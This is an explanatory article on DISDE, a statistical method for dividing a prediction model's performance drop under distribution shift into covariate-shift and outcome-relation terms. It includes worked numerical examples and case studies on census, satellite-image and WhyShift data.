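# Diagnosing model performance under distribution shift: the DISDE method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky

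## Why find out what caused a performance drop before trying to fix it?

DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) is a statistical method for explaining why a prediction model does worse on new data than on the data it was built from. A distribution shift is any difference between the two datasets, such as a different mix of patients at a second hospital or a job market that has changed since the last survey. DISDE splits the drop in performance into parts that come from different kinds of shift, so that people can choose a remedy that fits.

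Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky first presented the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, a poster at a 2022 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to his curriculum vitae (Namkoong, 2025), Namkoong has been an assistant professor at Columbia Business School since 2020, and Cai is one of his doctoral students in statistics. He and Yadlowsky had already worked together on causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies. A longer preprint followed in March 2023 and reached its fourth version that July. After a major revision, *Operations Research* published the article online on 18 December 2025 and then in its March–April 2026 issue, according to INFORMS's *In This Issue*. The journal version changes a study of satellite images, and its supplement includes a worked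 case about regret, which is a model's loss minus the loss of the best available model for the same distribution.

### Two ways for the data to change

Suppose developers train a model on 2018 census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and an agency then uses it in Maryland, where it makes more mistakes. "Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift" uses these two states in one of its case studies. West Virginia's population is the training distribution, P, and Maryland's is the target distribution, Q. The model's features, such as age, are the covariates, X, and whether the person has a job is the outcome, Y. A loss function scores each prediction against the true outcome. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

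That average depends on how common each kind of person is and on how often the model errs on people of that kind. Write p(x) and q(x) for the share of people with features x in West Virginia and in Maryland. Write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the conditional risk, meaning the model's average loss on people with those features in each state. Then:

- average loss in West Virginia = the sum, over all x, of p(x) × R_P(x)
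- average loss in Maryland = the sum, over all x, of q(x) × R_Q(x)

The model is the same in both lines. If the second figure is higher, the shares have changed, or the risks have, or both.

A change in the shares is an X shift, also called covariate shift. For example, Maryland might have more people of an age at which employment is hard to predict. A Y|X shift (read "Y given X") is a change in how the outcome is distributed among people with the same features. It can change the conditional risk even if the mix of people stays the same.

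A Y|X shift can occur even if employers behave the same way in both states. Suppose that in both West Virginia and Maryland, 80% of forty-year-old women with a degree have jobs, as do 60% of those without one. If 20% of these women hold a degree in West Virginia and 50% do in Maryland, their overall employment rates are 64% and 70%. A model that doesn't include education as a feature can't account for this difference. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the paper's case study, which deliberately left out educational attainment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. If the case study had included education, the same difference would have counted as an X shift. Whether a difference counts as a Y|X shift or an X shift therefore depends on what the developers chose to record as well as on how the two populations differ.

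### Why the size of the shift is a poor guide

A large change in a feature's distribution can leave a model's loss unchanged, so a team that compared the two sets of records and started with the features that had changed most might miss the cause of the drop. Suppose the share of people under 25 falls from 50% to 20%. If the model errs on 25% of both younger and older people, its error rate stays the same. If it errs on 10% of the younger group and 35% of the older one, its error rate rises from 22.5% to 30%. A much smaller change could raise the error rate by a similar amount if it brought in people on whom the model is nearly always wrong.

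The size of a change in Y|X doesn't show its effect on performance either, because some changes help. If the model predicts "employed" for all the forty-year-old women above, its error rate on them is 36% in West Virginia and 30% in Maryland. Such gains can also offset losses elsewhere, so the average error may stay the same even when the relation between features and outcomes has changed. Namkoong writes in a 2024 set of slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, that "Not all shifts matter for model performance". DISDE therefore measures each kind of shift by its effect on the loss.

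### The argument for diagnosis first

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky start from the fact that real shifts usually combine more than one kind of change. Maryland differs from West Virginia both in its mix of people and in things the census features leave out, and the error rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

The proportions matter because a remedy for one kind of shift can be useless against the other. The standard remedy for an X shift is to weight each West Virginian by q(x)/p(x), which is how many times as common people with the same features are in Maryland, and train the model again. This requires only the features of Marylanders, not a record of who among them has a job. But the outcomes in the reweighted sample still come from West Virginia, so if people with the same features have jobs at different rates in the two states, the new model learns West Virginia's rates. Reweighting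 also fails for kinds of people who are missing from the training data, because it can only change how much the sampled people count.

A Y|X shift calls instead for a missing feature, such as schooling, or for fresh outcomes from Maryland. Neither is the natural first step if performance dropped because the training data contained hardly any older people. The developers then need labelled examples of older people, meaning records that include the outcome. Operations Research's *In This Issue* (2026) describes DISDE as a practical guide to whether to adapt the model to the new data, adjust its covariates or collect new samples. The method divides the drop into three corresponding parts: a Y|X shift, an X shift towards cases familiar from training, and an X shift towards cases that training barely covered.

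These remedies also differ in cost. Collecting and labelling a large new sample costs far more than changing how a model is trained, and adding a schooling variable to the West Virginia records may cost less than surveying enough Marylanders to fit a new model. On her *Research* page, Cai describes a developer deciding whether to use a method that adapts the model or to collect more data and, if the latter, from where.

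In 2023, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky wrote that even the most advanced industrial monitoring systems could only detect a drop in a model's performance, not attribute it to a cause. They wanted machine learning to have something like the quality control that car and electronics manufacturers rely on. They concluded that the cause should be identified after a drop is detected and before anyone tries to fix it.

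*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* gives the sepsis model made by Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software, as an example of a failure that matters. The model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The evidence is a 2021 study the paper cites from *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in which Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on hospitalized patients at the University of Michigan. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the version tested in 2021 scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 for that version.

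A hospital with a score of 0.63 knows that it has a problem but little about what to do next, because different causes can produce the same score. Its patients may be older or sicker than those in the developer's data, in which case reweighting would recover much of the loss. Or its doctors may order blood tests at a different point in the illness, so that the same test record goes with a different chance of sepsis. In that case, the hospital could spend months on reweighting and still have the problem.

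DISDE needs outcomes from the target population to compute the model's loss there, so a team that has labelled Maryland data could skip the diagnosis and train on those data. The best reason to diagnose first is that estimating a few averages generally takes fewer labelled cases than fitting a good model from scratch, so a modest sample can show whether a bigger one is worth collecting. This advantage shrinks as the labelled sample grows, and a team with plenty of recent Maryland records has little reason to wait for a diagnosis before retraining.

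Other researchers also favor diagnosing a performance drop before trying to fix it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, call attribution critical for finding the root cause of a failure in deployment. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, first look for subgroups with unacceptably large drops, then for the variables behind them, and report that the fixes their method suggested worked in real-world experiments. *CausalShift* (2026), a preprint posted in June, says the root cause is "rarely diagnosed before adaptation is attempted" and proposes software that uses the diagnosis to choose a method.

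### The alternative of a model that withstands shifts

Much research on distribution shift instead tries to train a single model that will perform well wherever it is used. A leading approach, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), picks the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set", whereas ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The ambiguity set contains the distributions that the developer considers possible, usually those within some mathematical distance of P. For the employment model, the developer would try to limit the loss on the worst population within that distance of West Virginia's, without knowing that the model would be used in Maryland.

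Namkoong has published on DRO since 2016, and some of his papers show it working. One concerns an autocomplete service that retrains on its users' text. If its suggestions serve a minority badly, members of that minority leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the suggestions get worse. DRO reduced this effect by keeping performance even across groups. In his 2024 slides, Namkoong still considers DRO useful when developers can describe the likely shifts succinctly, as with demographic groups.

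He writes that existing algorithms "make assumptions about data distributions but do not check them". In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the assumption is the choice of ambiguity set, the set of distributions the model is trained to handle, which researchers tend to choose for mathematical convenience. He and his collaborators compared about 10,000 DRO models on census data and found that the type of model, such as tree-based or neural network, mattered more than the ambiguity set, whose effect was inconsistent across prediction tasks. DRO did not reliably improve accuracy even in the state where accuracy was lowest, which is close to the goal it was designed for, partly because the worst-case distributions it optimized for did not resemble the real target states.

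Many adaptation methods assume that Y|X stays fixed while X changes. Namkoong reports that Y|X shift was the main problem in 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations where performance dropped significantly. The data were all tables about people, and the sample included only pairs with a significant drop, so the figure is weak evidence about shifts in general. In image recognition, where researchers mostly study X shift, he says that larger training sets produced the robustness that specialized algorithms did not. But data is expensive, so he still sees a need for diagnosis there, to decide which data to collect.

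A diagnosis can also help with robust training. In another experiment, Namkoong and his collaborators applied a model of public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana and found that the relation between income and coverage had changed most. They then tried robust training with different ambiguity sets, the sets of possible shifts a model is trained to withstand, each limited to chosen variables. Performance varied greatly with the choice of variables. A developer who knows what tends to shift therefore has a better chance of preparing for the right worst case.

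Robust training can offer protection before anyone knows the target, which DISDE cannot do. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 commentary built around a real case of predicting which customers will leave a company, stresses that developers frequently lack the data their model will meet in use. A hospital switching on a sepsis alarm has no record yet of how the alarm performs on its own patients. The hospital's supplier can still apply standard distributionally robust optimization (DRO) in advance, because it needs no labelled target data, and even an imperfect safeguard may be worth having when the first errors affect seriously ill patients. DISDE cannot be used until staff have recorded outcomes for patients the model has already scored.

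## How does DISDE divide the drop and estimate each part?

DISDE measures the effect of a different mix of people by changing the mix while keeping the conditional risk fixed. To measure the effect of a changed relation between features and outcomes, it replaces the West Virginian risk, R_P, with the Maryland one, R_Q, on a fixed mix. Choosing the mix on which to compare the two risks is the hard part.

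### The shared distribution

If nobody in West Virginia has features x, the conditional risk R_P(x) is undefined, because there is no West Virginian outcome to compare with the model's prediction. R_Q(x) is likewise undefined if nobody in Maryland has features x. The difference R_Q(x) − R_P(x) is therefore defined only for kinds of people who live in both states, and any estimate of it will be poor if one state has only a few of them.

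Cai and colleagues make the comparison on a constructed population, the shared distribution S, which consists mainly of kinds of people who are common in both states. Its shares are:

s(x) proportional to p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

"Proportional to" means that the right-hand side is divided by its sum over all x, so that the shares add up to 1. The formula gives zero wherever p(x) or q(x) is zero. Elsewhere, its value before the division is between half the smaller share and the full smaller share, so a group counts for much in S only if it is common in both states. If the two states have the same mix, S has that mix too. Other formulas would also work, such as taking the smaller of the two shares.

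### The three terms

Write E_P[R_P] for the average of R_P over West Virginia's mix of people, E_S[R_P] for the average of the same risks over the shared mix, and so on. The whole drop is E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P]. DISDE divides it into:

- X shift from P to S: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- Y|X shift: E_S[R_Q − R_P], which equals E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
- X shift from S to Q: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

These terms add up to exactly the drop, because E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q] each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancel. The choice of S therefore affects how DISDE divides the drop but not the total. A term is negative if that part of the change helped the model.

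A large P-to-S term means that, even in West Virginia, the model did worse on the kinds of people the two states share than on West Virginians as a whole. This can happen if Maryland has more of the people whose outcomes the model already predicted poorly. The training data already contain such people, so Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting or another method that adapts a model to a new mix of cases.

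If the Y|X term is large, the model does worse in Maryland than in West Virginia on people with the same features. The suggested remedies are to collect new labelled data from Maryland or to add a missing feature.

A large S-to-Q term points to what Cai and colleagues call "newer examples", people on whom the model does badly and who either were missing from the training data or are more common in Maryland than in the shared mix. The authors suggest surveying such people and retraining or fine-tuning the model on the results.

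The division between the two X-shift terms is partly arbitrary. One uses West Virginian risks and the other uses Maryland risks, and how a group's effect is split between them may mean little. Cai and colleagues advise treating the two as qualitatively similar. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), which applies DISDE to a prediction model for tabular data, counts both as the contribution of X shift. The distinction still matters for a budget, because the S-to-Q term is the only one of the two that is a reason to collect new data.

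### A worked example

Suppose age is the only feature and the two populations look like this. All the figures are invented except the shares in S, which follow from the formula.

| Age group | Share in P | Share in Q | Share in S | R_P | R_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4/15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Middle-aged | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7/15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Older | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4/15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

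For the young group, p × q / (p + q) is 0.06 / 0.7, or about 0.086. The older group has the same value and the middle-aged group has 0.15. Dividing each by the total of about 0.321 gives the shares in S. The four averages are then:

- E_P[R_P] = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.15
- E_S[R_P] = 4/15 × 0.10 + 7/15 × 0.20 + 4/15 × 0.30 = 0.20
- E_S[R_Q] = 4/15 × 0.10 + 7/15 × 0.30 + 4/15 × 0.40 ≈ 0.273
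- E_Q[R_Q] = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.34

The error rate rises by 19 percentage points, from 15% to 34%. The X shift from P to S accounts for 5 of these points, the Y|X shift for about 7.3 and the X shift from S to Q for about 6.7. Reweighting targets the smallest of these parts. New labelled cases from Q, mostly middle-aged and older people, would help with the other two, so a team that could choose only one remedy would probably collect them.

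Now suppose the training population had no older people and was 70% young and 30% middle-aged. R_P is then undefined for the older group, and S gives that group no weight. The total drop becomes 21 points, and the three terms account for about 3.3, 6.3 and 11.4 points of it. More than half of the drop now comes from the X shift from S to Q, which is the desired result because the training data lacked the largest group in the target population. Older people may also have a different relation between features and outcomes in Q, but nobody can check this without older people in P.

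A simpler division uses only two terms. Singh and colleagues describe the standard version, which averages R_P over the target population instead of over a shared one. In the original example, that average is 0.25, so X shift accounts for 10 points and Y|X shift for 9. But the older group makes up 60% of this average and only 10% of the training population, so the result depends heavily on how the model performs on a small part of the training population. If the training data had no older people, the average could not be calculated. The result also depends on the order of the changes. Changing the risks first and the mix second gives 4 points for Y|X shift and 15 for X shift.

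The standard two-term version has an advantage, since its Y|X term describes the whole target population, while DISDE's describes only the part it shares with the training population. A hospital whose patients closely resemble those in the training data might reasonably prefer the standard version.

### From records to weights

With three age groups, a team can compute each group's risk directly. But real records have many features, so few people match on all of them, and the labelled sample from the target population may be small. Estimating R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for every x would then be very difficult. DISDE avoids this because it needs only the four averages.

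E_P[R_P] and E_Q[R_Q] are the model's average losses on the two samples. For the other two averages, DISDE weights the people in each sample so that the sample resembles S. A West Virginian with features x should get a weight proportional to s(x)/p(x), which by the definition of S is proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). This fraction is the probability that a person with features x, picked from a pool with equal numbers from each state, comes from Maryland, so a classifier can estimate it.

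The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss on a labelled sample from P and on one from Q.
2. Pool the two samples and compute α, the share of the pooled cases that come from Q.
3. Train a domain classifier on the features alone to estimate π(x), the probability that a pooled case with features x came from Q.
4. Turn these probabilities into importance weights:
   - w_P(x) = π(x) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))]
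   - w_Q(x) = (1 − π(x)) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))]
5. Multiply each P case's loss by its w_P, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. This estimates E_S[R_P]. Do the same for the Q cases with w_Q to estimate E_S[R_Q].
6. Subtract each of the four averages from the next to get the three terms.

In the worked example with samples of equal size, α is 1/2 and the formulas reduce to 2π(x) and 2(1 − π(x)). The factor of 2 cancels in step 5, so the classifier's probabilities can be used directly as weights. A perfect classifier would give a probability of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 for a young person, 1/2 for a middle-aged one and 6/7 for an older one.

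In a sample of 1,000 people from P, 600 are young, 300 are middle-aged and 100 are older. The model makes 60 errors on the young group, 60 on the middle-aged group and 30 on the older group. After weighting, these count as 8.6, 30 and 25.7 errors, or 64.3 in all. The weights of the 1,000 people add up to 321.4. Dividing 64.3 by 321.4 gives 0.20, the same value of E_S[R_P] as before, without using the shares in S.

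The correction for sample size matters because labelled target data are often scarce. Suppose the team has 900 cases from P and only 100 from Q. The classifier's probabilities that a case comes from Q then fall to about 0.018, 0.10 and 0.40. The formula for w_P turns these into 0.159, 0.556 and 0.952, which are in the same ratio as 1/7, 1/2 and 6/7, so the estimate is still 0.20. If the team used the uncorrected probabilities as weights, it would get 0.236, and the P-to-S term would grow from 5 points to 8.6 only because the sample from Q was small.

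DISDE can use any classifier that outputs probabilities. Cai and colleagues use random forests (combinations of many decision trees) for the census data and logistic regression for satellite images. They recommend training with logistic loss, because the true probabilities minimize it on average. They also suggest checking that the classifier's average probability is close to α. They derive confidence intervals to account for sampling error in the estimates.

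Namkoong describes the shared cases as those that the classifier can't confidently assign to P or Q. The comparison therefore depends on which features the classifier uses. In the journal version's supplement, Cai and colleagues warn against including a feature that identifies the dataset. If the records had a column for the state, for example, the classifier would always be right, every weight would be zero, and there would be no shared population on which to compare the risks.

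### Separate data and labelled cases

A flexible classifier can memorize which state each of its training records came from. It would then give those records probabilities near 0 or 1, and the two states would seem to have almost nobody in common. To prevent this, the team uses cross-fitting, which divides the records into several folds and, for each fold, trains a classifier on all the others. Each record then gets its probability from a classifier that was not trained on it, and the team can still use all the records in the final averages.

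*On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) explains that cross-fitting removes bias from black-box prediction algorithms. It also proves that cross-fitting usually still removes the key bias when related cases are divided as if they were independent. The proof concerns estimates of causal effects, but it is reassuring for DISDE too, since patients in one hospital or members of one household are seldom independent.

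The employment model also needs to be scored on data it wasn't trained on. Otherwise its loss in West Virginia would look too low, and part of the drop in Maryland would come from overfitting instead of a shift. In the census studies, the authors trained the employment model on 80% of the records from the training population. They used the remaining 20%, together with the target records, for the domain classifier and the decomposition, with three folds.

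Training the domain classifier requires only features, so a team can do it before knowing which Marylanders have jobs. With the Maryland features and the labelled West Virginian data, the team can also estimate the X shift from P to S. The other two terms contain R_Q, so estimating them requires outcomes from Maryland.

### The debt to causal inference

Researchers who estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary records have long had the same problem. Treated and untreated patients may differ in age or health, and some kinds of patients appear in only one group. The standard tool is the propensity score, the probability that a person with given features received the treatment. DISDE's domain classifier similarly estimates the probability that an example with given features came from the target population.

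Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, proposed estimating the effect only for people who have a reasonable chance of being in either group. In a well-known job-training dataset, where most of the untreated people were very unlike the trainees, their rule dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people. By their calculations, this reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 160,000. They also derived a version that uses weights instead of a cutoff. Under certain conditions, the best weight for people with propensity score e is proportional to e × (1 − e), which is largest at e = 1/2.

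Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) developed this idea into "overlap weights" in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*. Each person is weighted by the probability of belonging to the opposite group. With samples of equal size, these are exactly DISDE's weights. They never exceed 1, whereas the ordinary reweighting factor q(x)/p(x) has no upper limit. If a group made up 0.1% of the training population and 60% of the target, the ordinary factor would be 600, and a few records could determine the result. Li and colleagues also used the weights for comparisons that involve no treatment, such as medical spending in different racial groups. Those comparisons are closer to comparing a model's errors in two states.

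The answer then concerns a different population from the one the researchers first asked about, which Crump and colleagues accept openly. DISDE's Y|X term has the same limitation, but DISDE does not discard the rest of the population. Its two X-shift terms account for whatever the shared comparison leaves out, so the parts still add up to the whole drop.

### Replacing the features with something else

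The same calculation works for any quantity Z computed from a case's features and outcome. R_P(z) is then the model's average loss on P cases with Z = z, and the domain classifier uses Z alone to predict which distribution a case came from. The two outer terms measure a shift in Z, and the middle term measures a change in everything else about cases with the same Z.

Z can be a subset of the features. If a team uses only age as Z, any difference in schooling between people of the same age counts toward the middle term, even if the model uses schooling as a feature. This would suit a team that wants to know how much of a drop the age difference alone explains.

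For images, Cai and colleagues use a learned representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes just before its final layer. A large middle term then suggests that the relation between these numbers and the outcome changes between the two populations, so the network may have learned features that don't work for both. Z can also be information the model never uses, such as where a photograph was taken, as long as the same values occur in both datasets.

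If Z is the outcome, DISDE measures label shift, a change in how common each outcome is. Suppose a sepsis alarm misses 40% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others at each of two hospitals. Its error rate is 11.5% at the first hospital, where 5% of patients have sepsis, and 16% at the second, where 20% do. With the outcome as Z, the middle term is zero and the whole difference counts as label shift. If Z were the features instead, part of the difference would generally count as Y|X shift, because a patient with the same test results is more likely to have sepsis at the second hospital.

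*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) adapts DISDE to market research in which a large language model plays the part of consumers. It uses the same shared distribution but averages people's answers instead of a model's losses, so the three terms divide the error in an estimate such as average purchase intent. If the simulated panel has too many young urban shoppers, reweighting can correct the imbalance. If the simulated shoppers are keener to buy than real ones of the same kind, the company needs answers from real customers to correct the estimate, and without them it should not use the estimate.

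## What did the method find in real data, and did the remedies work?

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on three employment-prediction tasks built from 2018 US census data. They knew the shift in each task in advance. For each one, they ran the decomposition, applied a remedy and measured accuracy on the target population again. The decomposition's three terms are in percentage points of accuracy lost.

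| Training data | Target | X shift, P to S | Y\|X shift | X shift, S to Q | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out | Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | General population | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Train on people of all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | General population | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

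All three remedies raised accuracy, and DISDE attributed most of each drop to the kind of shift the authors had built in. The studies are therefore good evidence that the method can identify a known kind of shift, but weaker evidence that a team that didn't already know the shift would have found the right remedy.

### A missing feature

About three-quarters of the drop in performance from West Virginia to Maryland came from Y|X shift, as Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky expected. With education added as an input, the West Virginia model was about 70% accurate in Maryland, matching the original model's accuracy in West Virginia.

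However, DISDE didn't identify education as the missing feature. Cai and colleagues suggest that analysts could think of it from their knowledge of the subject, but they already knew it was missing because they had removed it themselves. Another team might have spent weeks collecting data on health or commuting first.

Education also helps predict employment within a single state, so adding it could have raised accuracy in Maryland even without a shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky count this as a further benefit of the remedy. But they give the new model's exact accuracy only for Maryland, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point gain came from correcting the shift. They also tried only one remedy in each study. DISDE gave them little reason to try reweighting in the West Virginia study, but showing that it failed would have strengthened the result.

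### Too few older people

In their studies of age, Cai and colleagues imagined a survey taken near a college campus. They expected employment to be easy to predict for people aged 25 or under, most of whom are still in school. A model trained only on this group lost about 17 points of accuracy on the general population.

The correct division of this drop is known. If the young people in the training data are typical of young people in the target population, the shared distribution is the same as the training distribution, so the P-to-S term is zero. The Y|X term is also zero, because people with the same features have jobs at the same rate in both datasets. DISDE estimates these terms as 0.23 and −0.01, both within one standard error of zero.

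Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky then found that the domain classifier relied most on age. A team that didn't know about the campus could have used this result to decide whom to survey. An X shift is easier to trace than a Y|X shift in this respect, because the features responsible are already in the records.

Training on people of all ages recovered only 7 of the 17 points, but a larger recovery may not have been possible. If older people's employment is harder to predict, perhaps no model can do as well on the general population as the original did on young people (83%). DISDE counts this extra difficulty as part of the drop, which is one reason the journal version analyzes regret.

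### Reweighting or new data?

The study that only over-sampled young people fits the authors' guidance less neatly. Its largest term by far is the X shift from S to Q, which they associate with collecting new data, but they chose reweighting instead and it worked.

Their reason was that including all ages in the training data had raised the P-to-S term to 2.03 points, from 0.23 in the study with only young people. Namkoong also calls this part of the drop "substantial" in his slides, though it is only 27% of the total. The difference between the two estimates is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.8 to 1.2 points if they are independent, depending on how the individual errors are calculated.

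A team with one failing model wouldn't have a more extreme version of the same shift for comparison. If the team simply acted on the largest term, it would pay for a survey it didn't need.

The S-to-Q term can be large even when the training data contain older people. Suppose, in an invented example, that 90% of the training population and 30% of the target population are young, and that only age affects the error rate. The formula for S then makes S 72% young. The P-to-S term covers the fall from 90% to 72% and the S-to-Q term covers the fall from 72% to 30%, so the S-to-Q term is 2.3 times as large. In the actual study, it was 2.5 times as large.

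Whether reweighting can work depends on how many older people are in the training sample. If they make up 10% of it, a sample of 100,000 has 10,000 of them, which is plenty to learn from, but a sample of 200 has only 20. DISDE's terms for a given model would have the same expected values in both cases, so a team that finds a large S-to-Q term should count the relevant training cases before collecting more.

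The 11-point gain from reweighting may also be partly due to the simplicity of the model. In the journal supplement, Cai and colleagues describe a random forest whose trees are at most two splits deep. Such a model can't fit both young and old people closely, so changing their weights can change its predictions a lot. A more flexible model could learn separate rules for the two groups from the original data and would probably gain less from reweighting.

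The table doesn't show that reweighting beats new data, because the two remedies may have been tested on different populations. Cai and colleagues call both targets the general population, but Namkoong's slides describe the target in the over-sampling study as an "evenly sampled population". It would also be odd for reweighted data to reach 80% on the same target where new data from all ages reached only 73%.

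### Why a remedy failed on satellite images

Cai and colleagues used DISDE to examine a remedy that other researchers had already found disappointing. The task is to identify how people use land or buildings from satellite images in the FMoW-WILDS dataset. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the two sets also differ in their mix of world regions.

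Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), uses only the labelled training images. The remedy, a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), also uses unlabelled target images. It is trained to represent each image in a way that helps predict land use in the training images but makes it hard for a classifier to tell which dataset the image came from. The hope is that if the old training images and new target images have similar representations, a rule learned on the old ones will also work on the new ones.

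Cai and colleagues ran DISDE on each network with its own representation in place of the features. The 2023 preprint gives these results, again in percentage points:

| Training method | Representation shift, P to S | Changed relation to land use | Representation shift, S to Q | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the loss due to representation shift from 7.44 points to 1.74. But the loss due to a changed relation between the representation and land use rose from about zero to 5.29, so the total barely fell. DANN was no more accurate than ERM on the new images.

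Making the representations of the two sets of images indistinguishable can itself cause errors. Suppose 20% of the old images and 40% of the new ones show housing, and the network makes no mistakes on the old images. If the representations have the same distribution in both sets, the final layer will label 20% of the new images as housing too, so at least 20% of its answers on the new images will be wrong. Cai and colleagues similarly suggest that making the representations indistinguishable may have been inappropriate.

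The large middle term is partly a consequence of how DISDE works. If a representation contains no clue to the dataset, DISDE can't distinguish P, Q and S, so the two outer terms are zero and the middle one contains the whole drop. The 5.29 points therefore show that DANN came close to its goal of matching the representations and that this hardly helped, which a developer who monitored only the match would have missed. They don't show that housing or farmland came to look different after 2013, because the middle term would contain the drop whatever its cause.

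Cai and colleagues didn't test a remedy for the satellite model, so this study supports using DISDE to explain a failure but doesn't show that it can guide a fix. The figures above come from the preprint. The journal supplement describes a single DANN network, trained from one random seed and downloaded from a public leaderboard, and its additional charts cover only DANN. Cai and colleagues still say in the journal article's abstract that DISDE helps to explain why certain adaptation methods fail on satellite images.

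### Shifts between states and cities

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE much more broadly in WhyShift, a collection of test cases they introduced in 2023 in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Namkoong is a co-author and Cai helped implement DISDE for the project, so WhyShift isn't an independent test of the method. In August 2025 the team revised the preprint and retitled it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, with Wang as first author.

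The collection uses three prediction tasks from census data and two from traffic data. For the main analysis, Liu and colleagues chose seven settings, each with one source of training data and one or more targets. They trained a model on each source with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and used DISDE to calculate the share of each drop that came from Y|X shift. They also picked one target per setting to illustrate the range of results:

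| Prediction task | Training data → target | Drop (points) | Share from Y\|X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
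| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In the last row, the researchers again created an X shift, drawing 80% of the training data from younger Californians and reversing the proportions in the target data. DISDE's result was as expected here too, with a different outcome and type of model.

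The R² column shows how well accuracy on the training population predicted accuracy on the target across 22 algorithms, each with 200 configurations. An R² of 1 means a perfect linear relation. The relation was strong in the two cases where X shift dominated and weaker in the other five. A team facing an X shift may therefore be able to choose a model by its accuracy on data from the training population, whereas under a Y|X shift it needs labelled target data for that choice too. In the Puerto Rico case, choosing configurations with target data substantially improved both DRO and tree-based models. Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule, and R² doesn't fall steadily as the share from Y|X shift rises.

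Namkoong's figure of 80% of 169 pairs comes from this paper, which counted a drop as significant if it exceeded 8 points. The percentage probably refers to fewer than 169 pairs, because 169 is the appendix's count of all pairs in the main analysis, before those with smaller drops were removed. Liu and colleagues also report that Y|X shift caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. All three percentages support the claim that Y|X shift was usually the larger part. But in about one pair in six, it accounted for only 50% to 60% of the drop, so correcting it would have left much of the drop in place.

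The pairs are also far from independent. Of the 169 pairs, 150 come from the three census tasks that compare states, and each of those tasks uses a single state for training (California, Mississippi or Nebraska). If the California model depends on something peculiar to California, that can affect 50 pairs at once.

Liu and colleagues think Y|X shift is common in tabular data because tables leave out many factors that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions. An image usually contains most of what a person would need to label it, so they don't expect the same pattern in image or language data.

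### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues used the income model to show how a diagnosis can lead to a remedy. They trained it on data from 20,000 Californians and obtained 4,000 labelled cases from Puerto Rico. DISDE attributed most of the 10.3-point drop in performance to Y|X shift, so they looked for the kinds of people for whom the relation between X and Y had changed most.

To do this, they trained one income model on each population, weighting both samples to resemble the shared distribution. They then fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The researchers reasoned that these jobs depend on communication and that Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. They therefore added English proficiency from the original census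 survey, and the drop shrank to 2.1 points.

This case goes further than the Maryland study because nobody had removed the missing feature on purpose. DISDE narrowed the problem to Y|X shift, the decision tree narrowed it to certain occupations, and the researchers proposed language as the missing feature. Liu and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

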